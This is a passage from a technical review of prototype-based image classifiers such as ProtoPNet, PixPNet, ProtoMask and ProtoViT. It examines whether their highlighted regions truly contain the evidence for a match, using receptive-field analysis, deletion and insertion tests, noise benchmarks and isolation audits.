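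On CUB, the top-k method needed an average of 239 prototypes (217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones), while ProtoPNet usually shows about ten. The distance-based method needed 671 pairs of cell and prototype for correct predictions and all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones.

For the birds, the average is so far above ten that the usual explanation is probably insufficient in most cases. Soria and colleagues infer that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, but an average above ten doesn't prove that, since a few very long explanations can raise an average. The calculation is also cautious, because it has to exclude every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce.

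In 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other ways of measuring similarity. These are their top-k results for CUB:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes needed, on average | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 1.0 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 0.2 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 1.0 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 2.1 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 | 0.3 |

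PIP-Net's explanations are much shorter, which Soria and colleagues attribute to its last layer being sparse and having no negative weights. The lengths vary widely, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 38. The distance-based methods ran out of time on CUB for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

The guarantee applies at the level of the feature map. It covers every image whose patch embeddings satisfy the stated facts, but it doesn't identify which pixels must be kept for those facts to remain true. If someone keeps the pixels in the highlighted box and changes the rest, the embeddings may stop satisfying the facts, and the guarantee would no longer apply. In Wolf and colleagues' two-layer network, where the evidence for the bottom-right cell lies in the top-left pixel, an abductive latent explanation would correctly identify the cell, but the box would still mark the wrong corner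 of the image.

One could extend the guarantee to pixels by keeping the whole theoretical receptive field of every cell involved. With ResNet-34, this means keeping the entire photograph, so the guarantee would be only that the same photograph gets the same class.

Other formal methods do work on pixels. They search for a set of pixels that guarantees the predicted class however the other pixels change, or as long as those changes stay within a given limit. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and Soria and colleagues note that these methods rely on solvers that need a lot of computation. Such a method could prove that the pixels in a box are enough for a prototype match if it were applied to that prototype's similarity score instead of the class.

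## Can a convolutional network be made to use only the highlighted region?

If a match depends on most of the photograph, a better map can show this but not change it. An explanation based on only one part of the bird requires a network whose matches depend on less of the image. Researchers have built backbones with narrow receptive fields, trained ordinary backbones not to use what lies outside the box, and cut the photograph into pieces before passing them to the backbone.

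### Backbones with narrow receptive fields

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field. The resulting networks, called BagNets, have receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Fields this small allow few 3 by 3 kernels. By the receptive-field formula, five of them, placed where neighbouring cells are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels apart, give successive widths of 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels. A 33-pixel square covers 2.2% of a 224-pixel photograph, about as much as one cell of ProtoPNet's grid.

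A BagNet computes class scores for each patch separately and averages them over the image. Each patch therefore contributes a fixed amount to the total, whatever the rest of the photograph contains. On ImageNet, the right class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of photographs with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. The narrow field also makes BagNets slower. They processed about 155 images per second, compared with about 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less and so have more cells to compute.

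The small loss of accuracy suggests that ordinary networks also rely mostly on local evidence. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the effects of masking each patch separately added up to nearly the effect of masking them all together if the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, distant patches interacted more.

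A narrow receptive field does not stop a network from learning a shortcut. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. But a user who sees that patch can recognise the shortcut, because the fish outside it cannot have contributed to the patch's score. With a wide receptive field, the fish could have contributed to the score even if the highlighted box covered only the fingers.

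In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) combined a 33-pixel BagNet with ProtoPNet's prototypes. Their network, Proto-BagNet, was built to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. Each of its ten prototypes comes from a square that covers 0.4% of a scan, and a prototype's score is the average over the five cells that match it best.

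On 498 test scans, Proto-BagNet was 96.8% accurate and ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 was 99.8% accurate, so Proto-BagNet made about 16 errors and ProtoPNet made one. The narrow receptive field probably explains only part of the difference, since a BagNet without prototypes reached 98.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other changes, such as extra loss terms, also trade off against accuracy.

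ProtoPNet's usual procedure draws a box around the top 5% of the enlarged map. Even with the BagNet, these boxes enclosed almost the entire retina, because the evidence was spread over the scan. A narrow receptive field therefore helps the user only if the highlighted region matches it. Proto-BagNet instead shows a 33-pixel square around each of the best-matching cells.

Djoumessi and colleagues checked these squares by masking everything else in the test scans. There are at most 50 squares across all prototypes, and together they cover no more than 22% of a scan. The AUC, the probability that a diseased scan gets a higher score than a healthy one, changed by only 0.0002. The architecture guarantees part of this result, because a cell whose whole field stays visible keeps the same score. Masking could only have changed the outcome by making some other cell match better, such as one at the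 edge of a masked area. The test also kept all the squares visible together, so it doesn't show that the few squares in a short explanation would be enough.

### PixPNet: cutting off the last layers

A bird's head, unlike drusen, often does not fit into 33 pixels. For birds and cars, Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, which keeps the kernels of a standard backbone and removes its last layers. To decide where to cut, they trained many shortened backbones on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and compared their accuracy and mean receptive field. They kept each backbone for which no other had both higher accuracy and a smaller receptive field, hoping to find a "Goldilocks" zone in which the field is small enough to show a part and large enough for the network to recognise it.

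PixPNet also has a simpler last layer than ProtoPNet. The score for a species is the unweighted sum of the similarity scores of its 10 prototypes, so an explanation contains 10 numbers. A full explanation of one class score in ProtoPNet contains 4,000 numbers, because it includes a similarity and a weight for each of the 2,000 prototypes.

To make its heat map, PixPNet gives every pixel in a cell's exact receptive field that cell's similarity score. Where fields overlap, a pixel keeps the highest score. In VGG-13 cut after its fourth pooling layer, for example, each field is 76 pixels wide and neighbouring fields are offset by 16 pixels. If one cell scores 2.0 and the cell to its right scores 1.8, the map has a 76-pixel square of 2.0 and a 16-pixel-wide strip of 1.8 to its right. To show a single match, PixPNet marks the field of the highest-scoring cell.

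Altering pixels outside the best-scoring cell's receptive field leaves that cell's score unchanged. The network uses the highest score in the map, so the prototype's score can only stay the same or rise. PAC is the relative fall in a prototype's score when noise alters only pixels outside the box shown to the user. If the box covers the whole receptive field, PAC cannot be above zero for any weights or any attack. The match can still move to another cell if the altered pixels raise that cell's score above the original best.

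How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the receptive field. The table gives results for uncropped bird photographs. The widths follow from the receptive-field formula, and the last two columns come from a test described below.

| Backbone | Cut after | Field width (pixels) | Mean receptive field (%) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels to recovery, exact fields (%) | Pixels to recovery, enlarged map (%) |
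|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 4th pooling | 70 | 8.3 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 30.5 |
| VGG-13 | 4th pooling | 76 | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16 | 4th pooling | 100 | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-19 | 4th pooling | 124 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| VGG-13 | 5th pooling | 156 | 33.5 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 99.2 |
| VGG-16 | 5th pooling | 212 | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19 | 5th pooling | 268 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
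| ResNeXt | 3rd stage | Whole image | 100 | 81.8 | – | – |

Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts, and they apply this claim to every version in their main comparison. But in the most accurate version, every cell can depend on every pixel in the photograph, so localisation to object parts is not guaranteed. VGG-16 cut after the fifth pooling layer is hardly better, since it has the same convolutional layers as the 2018 ProtoPNet, with receptive fields almost as wide as the photograph.

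The claim is reasonable only for the cuts after the fourth pooling layer. Even there, the smallest squares are 70 to 76 pixels wide, which is larger than ProtoPNet's typical 57-pixel box and large enough to contain a small bird.

Cutting the backbone after the fourth pooling layer instead of the fifth lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with VGG-13, 3.4 with VGG-16 and 3.0 with VGG-19. The loss was larger on photographs of cars, where VGG-16's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 80.1%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the receptive field, because the cut also removes layers. Another option is to keep the depth and shrink the kernels, as in the BagNets.

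Comparisons with earlier prototype networks are less informative. Most of those networks used photographs cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, which can inflate the reported accuracy. They tuned PixPNet on separate validation photographs instead.

Networks with narrower receptive fields also had lower stability scores. This score measures whether the bird parts inside a fixed 72-pixel box stay the same under noise. The full-image ResNeXt scored 64.7%, while VGG-13, cut after the fourth pooling layer, scored 45.0%. A noisy head may be harder to distinguish from a noisy wing when each cell has less context.

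### The relevance ordering test

Carmichael and colleagues compared their map with the enlarged one using the *relevance ordering test*, which they took from Gautam and colleagues. The test is a deletion test in reverse. It starts with an image of random noise and restores the real photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest, and records the prototype's similarity score at each step. The better the map, the fewer pixels are needed to recover the original score.

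With VGG-16 cut after the fifth pooling layer, the score recovered after 32.0% of the pixels with the exact fields and after 55.5% with the enlarged map. The exact fields also did better on every other backbone tested.

Part of this advantage comes from an added assumption that pixels near the centre of a field usually matter more. The exact fields alone would give every pixel in the best field the same value, so the test would restore those pixels in an arbitrary order. PixPNet therefore multiplies each field by a bell curve centred on it. Carmichael and colleagues report that this improves the test results, especially for large fields. The test thus measures the exact fields combined with a guess about the effective field.

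The bell curve is also very flat. Its standard deviation equals the full width of the field, so a corner pixel still gets 78% of the weight of the central pixel. The test may then restore pixels from a neighbouring field before it reaches the corners of the best one. This may be why VGG-13 needed 13.0% of the pixels even though a single 76-pixel field covers only 11.5% of the image.

The recovery percentages are also erratic. With backbones cut after the fourth pooling layer, recovering the original score using the enlarged map took 84.1% of the pixels for VGG-13 but 35.5% for VGG-16. The areas under the two curves, scaled so that 1 means the original score throughout, were almost equal at 0.88 and 0.89. For the exact fields, the areas were 0.97 and 1.02. An area above 1 means that partly restored images matched the prototype better, on average, than the real photograph did, so reaching the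 original score does not prove that the original evidence has been restored.

The test also gave a different result from Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion tests, where relevance propagation beat the enlarged map on every network. Carmichael and colleagues could run relevance propagation only on ResNets. On a shortened ResNet-18, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, compared with 4.1% for the exact fields and 96.8% for the enlarged map. On a shortened ResNet-50, it needed all of the pixels, and its area was smaller than the enlarged map's (0.34 against 0.42).

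The two tests probably favour differently shaped maps. Relevance propagation picks scattered pixels, and a 3 by 3 kernel can detect little from one real pixel surrounded by noise, while a compact block restores whole patterns. In a deletion test, however, scattered black pixels disturb more kernels than a block with the same number of pixels. So neither test alone is enough to determine which map is more faithful. PixPNet's architecture, which rules out any influence from outside the receptive field, supports its map more strongly than these percentages do.

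### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues left the backbone as it was and changed the training, using two techniques. The first is an *alignment loss*, which they compute in these steps:

1. Run a training photograph through the network and pick a random prototype of the correct class.
2. Enlarge its similarity map and keep the region above the 90th percentile.
3. Paint everything else black and run the masked photograph through the network.
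4. Add a penalty to the training loss, equal to a weight times the distance between the old and the new similarity maps.

If the match depended only on the region, the best cell would score the same in both runs. The second run lengthens training by about 40%.

The other technique, *masking augmentation*, takes almost no extra time. In half of the training photographs, it replaces one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or adds noise to them. Each side of a rectangle measures 10% to 50% of the image, so the rectangles together affect a little over a quarter of an altered photograph on average. The network has to recognise birds when any part may be missing, which discourages it from relying on distant pixels.

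The table shows results for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 on the benchmark that adds crafted noise outside the box. PLC is the change in the box's location. The rows with the alignment loss use its highest weight, 10.

| Photographs | Training | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | Accuracy lost to the noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 24.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| Birds | Alignment loss | 18.3 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
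| Birds | Masking augmentation | 16.7 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Birds | Both | 8.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Cars | Ordinary | 35.3 | 28.4 | 10.0 |
| Cars | Alignment loss | 21.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Cars | Masking augmentation | 35.2 | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| Cars | Both | 12.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

With both techniques, PAC on birds fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.5%. Masking augmentation alone raised accuracy to 78.6%.

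The alignment loss alone is less convincing. On cars it reduced PAC from 28.4% to 1.7%, but the noise still lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, as much as with ordinary training. Some of that drop could be legitimate, because the noise covers regions that other prototypes use. But adding masking augmentation reduced the drop to 1.4 points, so most of it was avoidable.

A change of scale could produce this pattern. The alignment loss falls when the two similarity maps get closer together, and making all matches looser can bring them closer because ProtoPNet's logarithm is flatter for looser matches. A network with looser matches would have a lower PAC even if the surroundings moved its patch embeddings as far as before. Comparing the squared distances of the best matches before and after the training would test this.

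On cars, masking augmentation alone gave almost the same figures as ordinary training, which is odd because it worked well on birds. Combining it with the alignment loss at its lowest weight, 0.1, reduced the drop in accuracy to 3.0 points, which neither technique did alone. The two techniques may interact, or the augmentation may not have been active in the runs without the alignment loss.

The benefit varied between networks. For TesNet on birds, masking augmentation alone lowered PAC from 3.4% to 0.1% and raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.6%. With both techniques, ProtoTree's PAC fell from 6.5% to 1.7%, and its loss of accuracy shrank from 12.1 to 4.9 points. ProtoPool barely improved; its PAC fell from 11.2% to 8.4%. Sacha and colleagues link this to its similarity function. That function subtracts the average over all cells, so the score would depend on the surroundings even if each patch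 embedding were perfectly local.

### Less context, or resistance to one attack?

The improvement extends beyond the alterations used in training. The alignment loss uses black surroundings and the augmentation uses random rectangles, while the benchmark uses noise crafted against the trained network. A network that had only learned to handle black pixels would probably be less robust to such noise.

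But the network may also have learned to treat masked photographs differently. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks can base their predictions on the pattern of the masked areas rather than the remaining pixels. A network could lower the alignment loss by using only the highlighted region when its surroundings are black, while still using context in ordinary photographs. The augmentation makes this harder because its rectangles vary in position and filling.

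Training on noisy rectangles could also make a network more resistant to noise in general, without making its patch embeddings more local. The benchmark can't distinguish these effects because it has no control with noise inside the box and its gradient search can miss larger changes that would still alter the match.

The training generally stopped helping when Sacha and colleagues tried a variant of the loss that replaces the sharp black mask with one that fades gradually. Without the augmentation, ProtoTree's PAC rose from 6.5% to between 8.0% and 10.7%, depending on the weight of the loss. A weaker effect is expected because the faded mask leaves more of the surroundings visible, but a rise means that the benefit depends on details of the mask, which is a further reason for caution.

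A better test would change the actual context, for example by pasting the bird onto other backgrounds or using FunnyBirds images with parts removed. A stricter test would encode each region on its own, as Tomczyk and colleagues did with vision transformers. Until someone runs such tests on these networks, the results show only that the training greatly reduces the effect of one attack. It probably also reduces the use of context, but by an unknown amount. The theoretical receptive field of ResNet-34 still covers the whole image, so the training doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore context in a new photograph.

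### Cutting the photograph first

*ProtoMask* restricts the input instead of the backbone. A segmentation model first outlines the objects and their parts in the photograph. The ProtoMask network then crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle around each outline, enlarges each crop and runs it separately through a ResNet-50, which produces one vector per crop. The network compares these vectors with its prototypes and, like ProtoPNet, keeps the highest score for each prototype.

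ResNet-50's receptive field can still cover the whole crop, but can't extend beyond it. If a crop contains only the head, no pixel of the tail enters the calculation.

The experiments used two segmentation models, SAM2 and SLIT. SAM2's outlines can overlap, so it can outline both a bird and its head, while SLIT divides the photograph into separate pieces. The network used 11 crops per bird photograph with SAM2 and 8 with SLIT. ProtoPNet had the same backbone and training routine. The routine was not tuned for each network, so ProtoPNet's accuracy is lower than in other studies.

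| Network | Birds (%) | Dogs (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | 60.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| ProtoPNet, photographs cropped to the object | 68.6 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| ProtoPNet, whole photographs | 63.5 | 72.1 | 73.4 |

With SAM2, ProtoMask was 9.5 points more accurate on birds than ProtoPNet was on whole photographs. Much of this difference probably comes from enlarging the bird. Cropping the photographs to the bird raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by about 5 points, and ProtoMask's crops enlarge the bird in a similar way, without needing a person to draw a box around it.

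The choice of segmenter matters more than anything else in the table. Replacing SAM2 with SLIT lowered the score by 12 to 16 points. Neither segmenter reliably outlined the same part in different photographs, and a prototype for a part such as the throat is of little use if the segmenter rarely outlines it. In a sample of the bird photographs, the average SAM2 outline had a counterpart showing the same parts in only 9.0% of the other photographs of its species. For SLIT, the figure was 7.5%.

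The network seems to have come to rely on the outline of the whole bird, the only outline it reliably had. The regions shown for its prototypes covered 43% of the bird on average, compared with 22% for ProtoPNet on whole photographs. Only about 6% of its prototypes were consistent, meaning they stayed on the same body part across photographs, compared with 64% for ProtoPNet. Different prototypes also tended to highlight the same place. Such an explanation may correctly show which pixels the match used, but a reader learns little more from it than that one bird looks like another.

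(ProtoMask draws its final picture by relevance propagation within the crop, so the uncertainties of that method return if the user looks only at the highlighted pixels. The guarantee covers the crop as a whole.)

### What the shape of a cut can reveal

Cropping does not remove all information about the rest of the photograph, because the segmenter works on the whole image, and pixels outside an outline can affect where it draws that outline. If the background changes from leaves to sky, the segmenter may merge the head with the breast, which would change the crop, the vector and the score. ProtoMask's guarantee therefore holds only for a fixed set of crops. A test that alters pixels outside a crop would have to rerun the segmenter to measure the full effect.

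The shape of a cut can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in tests that remove pixels and then retrain the classifier. In one example, the classifier has to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Blacking out the object removes all its pixels, but a retrained classifier can still get the side right from the position of the black area.

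A masked region's outline can reveal even more than its position. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blanking out an obelisk or a pair of sunglasses leaves a silhouette that conveys much about the class, particularly when the fill colour is similar to the object's own.

ProtoMask reduces this problem by using rectangles. The backbone receives everything inside the rectangle, including some background, but not the outline itself. The crop's proportions and magnification can still be clues. A tight rectangle around a long-tailed bird is longer than one around a wren, and a crop from a small outline is blurrier after enlargement. These clues are weak compared with a silhouette. Blanking out everything beyond the outline would exclude more background but reveal the full shape, so that version would need a control in which the network receives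 only the blank shapes.

### What each approach guarantees and costs

The networks below differ in backbone and training, so the table compares each with its own closest baseline on birds.

| Approach | Which pixels can affect a match | Change in accuracy | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPNet, VGG-13 cut after the 4th pooling layer | Only those in a 76-pixel square | −2.8 points against the cut after the 5th | A fixed region size, lower stability |
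| ProtoPNet with alignment loss and masking augmentation | All of them, though apparently much less outside the box | +0.1 points against ordinary training | About 40% more training time |
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | Only those in the crop, once the crops are fixed | +9.5 points against ProtoPNet on whole photographs | A segmentation model and 11 runs of the backbone per photograph |

PixPNet gives the strongest guarantee, because one can verify it from the layer list without testing the trained network. But the guarantee applies to the square as a whole and doesn't identify which pixels inside it mattered. If the square contains a head and some leaves, the match may depend on the leaves. Cropping the square further to make it look more like a part removes the guarantee.

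The special training suits cases where accuracy matters most and an approximate box is acceptable. It keeps the box small, but the user has to rely on an average over test photographs. ProtoMask suits cases where a segmenter reliably finds the same parts. The experiments suggest that segmenters don't yet do this for birds.

A narrow receptive field and the special training could also work together. With VGG-16, whose field is narrower than that of ResNet-34, Sacha and colleagues reduced ProtoPNet's PAC from 7.0% to 2.2% and raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 74.6%. Cutting the backbone after the fourth pooling layer would exclude everything beyond a 100-pixel square, and the training could concentrate the influence on a smaller area inside it. The gain in accuracy from the training might also offset some of the loss from the cut.

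## Do prototype explanations of vision transformers have the same fault?

Many newer prototype networks use a *vision transformer* as their backbone. It has no kernels whose width could limit how much of the photograph a patch embedding depends on. It cuts the photograph into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a *token*. With squares of that size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The last layer's tokens are the patch embeddings that the network compares with its prototypes.

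### One layer reaches the whole image

Tokens exchange information through *self-attention*. For each pair of tokens i and j, a self-attention layer computes a score s_ij from their contents and converts the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The layer multiplies every token by a learned matrix, adds up the results using these weights, and adds the sum to token i. If there were only three tokens and the scores for the first were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets a contribution from every other token, however low the score. The theoretical receptive field of every token is therefore the whole image after one layer, whereas ResNet-34 needs 24 convolutional layers to cover the whole image.

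Most vision transformers also have a *class token*, which does not start from any square of the image. It gathers information from all the other tokens, and the classifier usually computes its decision from this token.

### When a feature responds in the wrong place

As in convolutional networks, a theoretical receptive field that covers the whole image does not show how much distant pixels matter. The bell-shaped profiles measured in convolutional networks are averages over many photographs. Kim, Han and Kwak's *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) instead uses an *instance-specific effective receptive field*, a map of how much each part of one photograph contributed to one activation. For transformers, the paper computes this map with a form of relevance propagation adapted to attention.

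They examined CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with text. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each token as a combination of a few learned features. Like a prototype, each feature gives every token a score. A feature they named "Despair" scored highest on a token over a bare patch of floor, but the map traced the score to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another feature, "Three", scored highest at seemingly arbitrary places. Its maps marked three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. In these cases, a box around the highest-scoring token would have missed the evidence.

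An insertion test by Kim and colleagues supports the maps. They restored patches to a blank image, and the activation generally came back faster with the patches the maps ranked highest than with the patches where the feature itself was strongest.

Features like these are a minority. In an earlier study of the same transformer, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose strongest patches did not coincide with the traced evidence. They found few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token, but about 14% at layer 22. Attention can reach the whole image at once, but for most features the strongest patches coincide with the evidence until late in the network, where prototype networks take their embeddings.

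Han and colleagues acknowledge that this count is subjective. It also includes only features that respond in visibly the wrong place, so it misses any that respond on the beak but depend partly on the legs. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of a bird's parts, such as bill colour, from the features of a single part. With DINOv3, a transformer pretrained without labels, features from the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as features from the right one.

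Real correlations between parts could produce this result. For example, birds with black bills may tend to have black legs. Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with *early masking*, in which the transformer encodes each part without seeing the rest of the bird, so a wrong part can help only through real correlations. The right part had a much larger advantage over the wrong ones with early masking, so most of the earlier similarity between them came from the mixing of tokens. They found this in several pretrained transformers, even though these keep enough information about position to outline objects well.

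### Keeping the matches in one place

Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, first tried ProtoPNet's prototypes on ordinary vision transformers. The high similarity scores were scattered over the image, often on the background, a problem they call "prototype distraction". They also report a notable loss of accuracy, but their own figures for ProtoPNet show hardly any. With one backbone, ProtoPNet reached 84.0% on the CUB birds, compared with 84.3% for the backbone alone, and with a smaller backbone it did slightly better than that backbone alone. If prototypes that match the background still identify the species, the background tokens probably contain information about the bird.

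The ProtoPFormer network has two measures against distraction. The first is a foreground mask. The network multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each token influenced the class token, and keeps the 81 most influential of the 196 tokens. In the last layer, it sets the attention weights of the other 115 to zero, but the earlier layers have already mixed background and foreground.

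The second measure is an extra loss term that fits a bell curve to each prototype's similarity map and penalises wide curves and curves of the same class that lie close together. This gathers the high scores into compact, separate spots but does not restrict which pixels produced them, so the heat maps look more plausible but are not necessarily more faithful. ProtoPFormer also skips projection because it lowered accuracy, so its prototypes are not embeddings of actual training patches.

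*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* introduces ProtoViT, which keeps projection. Each prototype has up to four vectors, and the network matches each of them to a different token. Each new match must lie next to the previous one, and a loss term keeps a prototype's vectors similar to one another. ProtoViT highlights the matched tokens' own squares, so it doesn't need to enlarge a similarity map. The squares show exactly which tokens matched, but those tokens may contain information from anywhere in the image.

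ProtoViT even adds information from the whole image on purpose, by subtracting the class token from every other token before matching. Leaving this step out lowered accuracy on birds from 85.4% to 84.1%, but the boxes then moved by 17.8% instead of 21.7% in Sacha and colleagues' benchmark, which adds crafted noise outside the box. Without the adjacency rule and the extra loss term, the boxes moved by 35.9%.

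The ProtoViT paper says that the network is "not entirely immune" to misalignment but is about as reliable as convolutional prototype networks. It bases this on the benchmark, in which the noise lowered ProtoViT's accuracy by only 2.6 points. But the noise leaves the surroundings largely recognisable, so a network could do well on this test and still depend on them.

### Encoding each region alone

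Tomczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test, which they call an *isolation audit*:

1. Run the trained network normally and note which regions its explanation highlights.
2. Take the tokens of one region and remove all other patch tokens, so that attention has nothing else to draw on.
3. Run these tokens through every layer, and repeat this for each region.
4. Apply the network's own decision rule to the results.

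If the evidence for each region came from that region, isolating the regions should hardly change the predictions. Tomczyk and colleagues also retrained the last four layers and the classifier under isolation, to see how much of the lost accuracy each network could recover. ProtoPNet here has a transformer backbone. PDiscoFormer divides the object into a fixed set of parts, and SOP already encodes its groups of patches separately. The network by Zhu and colleagues builds its prototypes by clustering the tokens of each species. Each cell gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the original, isolated and retrained networks.

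| Network | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 / 42.6 / 54.3 | 90.8 / 42.8 / 60.0 | 84.2 / 33.8 / 56.2 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 / 35.7 / 43.1 | 90.8 / 40.4 / 52.0 | 84.3 / 38.8 / 60.2 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 / 0.7 / 15.4 | 90.2 / 0.6 / 21.4 | 86.1 / 1.3 / 33.6 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 / 55.9 / 85.1 | 85.6 / 30.8 / 88.1 | 50.6 / 29.5 / 84.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 / 56.6 / 80.3 | 94.2 / 1.9 / 21.9 | 91.0 / 30.2 / 81.9 |
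| SOP | 80.5 / 75.5 / 87.9 | 14.6 / 15.2 / 64.2 | 60.4 / 50.0 / 82.1 |

On birds, isolation lowered the scores of PDiscoFormer and Zhu and colleagues' network by 33 points each, ProtoPNet's by 40, ProtoPFormer's by 48 and ProtoViT's by 82. ProtoViT, which had done well on the noise benchmark, fell almost to chance. The losses were sometimes much smaller on easier tasks. PDiscoFormer lost less than 2 points on photographs of flowers, and Zhu and colleagues' network lost about 5 points on a set with only ten kinds of object.

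ProtoPNet's regions together cover the whole photograph, so the isolated network still receives every pixel, but in separate pieces. It loses 40 points because the pieces can no longer exchange information. ProtoViT's regions cover 16% of the photograph. Even when Tomczyk and colleagues encoded all of them as one region, accuracy reached only 22.3%.

### Are isolated regions just unfamiliar?

A transformer trained on whole photographs has never been given only a few tokens, so it might fail on them even if it normally used only local evidence. Retraining addresses this problem, with results that vary by network. On birds, PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost, so we can infer little from most of that loss about whether its regions contain enough evidence. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of the 40 points it had lost, and ProtoPFormer only 7 of 48.

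A failure to recover doesn't prove that the regions lack the evidence, because the retraining may have gone badly. When Tomczyk and colleagues retrained all twelve layers of Zhu and colleagues' network instead of the last four, accuracy on birds fell from 80.3% to 76.8%. ProtoViT's result is also partly due to the small size of its regions. With larger regions that each covered a substantial part of the bird, its accuracy after retraining was 44.8% instead of 15.4%, still far below the original 82.5%.

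Other controls rule out a fault in the procedure. Encoding the whole photograph as a single region reproduced most of the networks' original accuracy. Removing tokens and blocking the attention between regions gave the same results in the two networks where Tomczyk and colleagues compared them. Accuracy fell steadily as they divided the photograph into more regions. In Zhu and colleagues' network, it fell from 87.8% with one region to 56.5% with five. Dividing the photograph into arbitrary compact pieces caused a similar fall, which fits either explanation, since small pieces are both less informative and less familiar.

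Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that comes from other regions. The audit shows that these networks, as trained, need information to pass between regions, but it doesn't measure how much each region's score depends on that information.

Tomczyk and colleagues also trained Zhu and colleagues' network with ViT-g, a much larger backbone. When they encoded only the tokens that this network had labelled as background, it identified the right species in 90.0% of photographs, compared with 9.3% when they encoded only the foreground. No classifier is likely to distinguish 200 species this well from branches and sky, so the network may have swapped the labels and labelled most of the bird as background. This explanation is simpler than Tomczyk and colleagues' conclusion that the larger backbone places its evidence in the background.

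If so, the result is still evidence of mixing. With full attention, the model identified about 90% of the birds from the supposed foreground tokens alone, even though most of those tokens would have been outside the bird.

### Painting over a part

Tomczyk and colleagues also measured the mixing in pixels, without removing any tokens. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that a network reports for region n of photograph x. One altered photograph, x_n, has every other explained region painted over, and another, x_−n, has only region n painted over. The two measures are

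cross = Σ |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

retained = Σ |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ |e_n(x)|

Suppose a head, a wing and a tail have 4, 3 and 1 points of evidence. If painting over all the other parts changes these to 3, 4 and 1, cross is (1 + 1 + 0)/8, or 25%. If painting over each part itself leaves it with 3, 3 and 0.8 points, retained is 6.8/8, or 85%. If the regions were perfectly separate, cross would be zero and retained would be small.

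The table gives averages over 200 bird photographs, with the mean colour as the paint. The last two rows are for IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, with and without attention between its parts.

| Network | Cross (%) | Retained (%) | Share of the image in the explained regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 | 41.3 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 | 16.2 |
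| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 | 22.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7 | 85.6 | 46.2 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 11.6 | 21.1 |
| IsoPartFormer, full attention | 20.4 | 86.0 | 33.2 |
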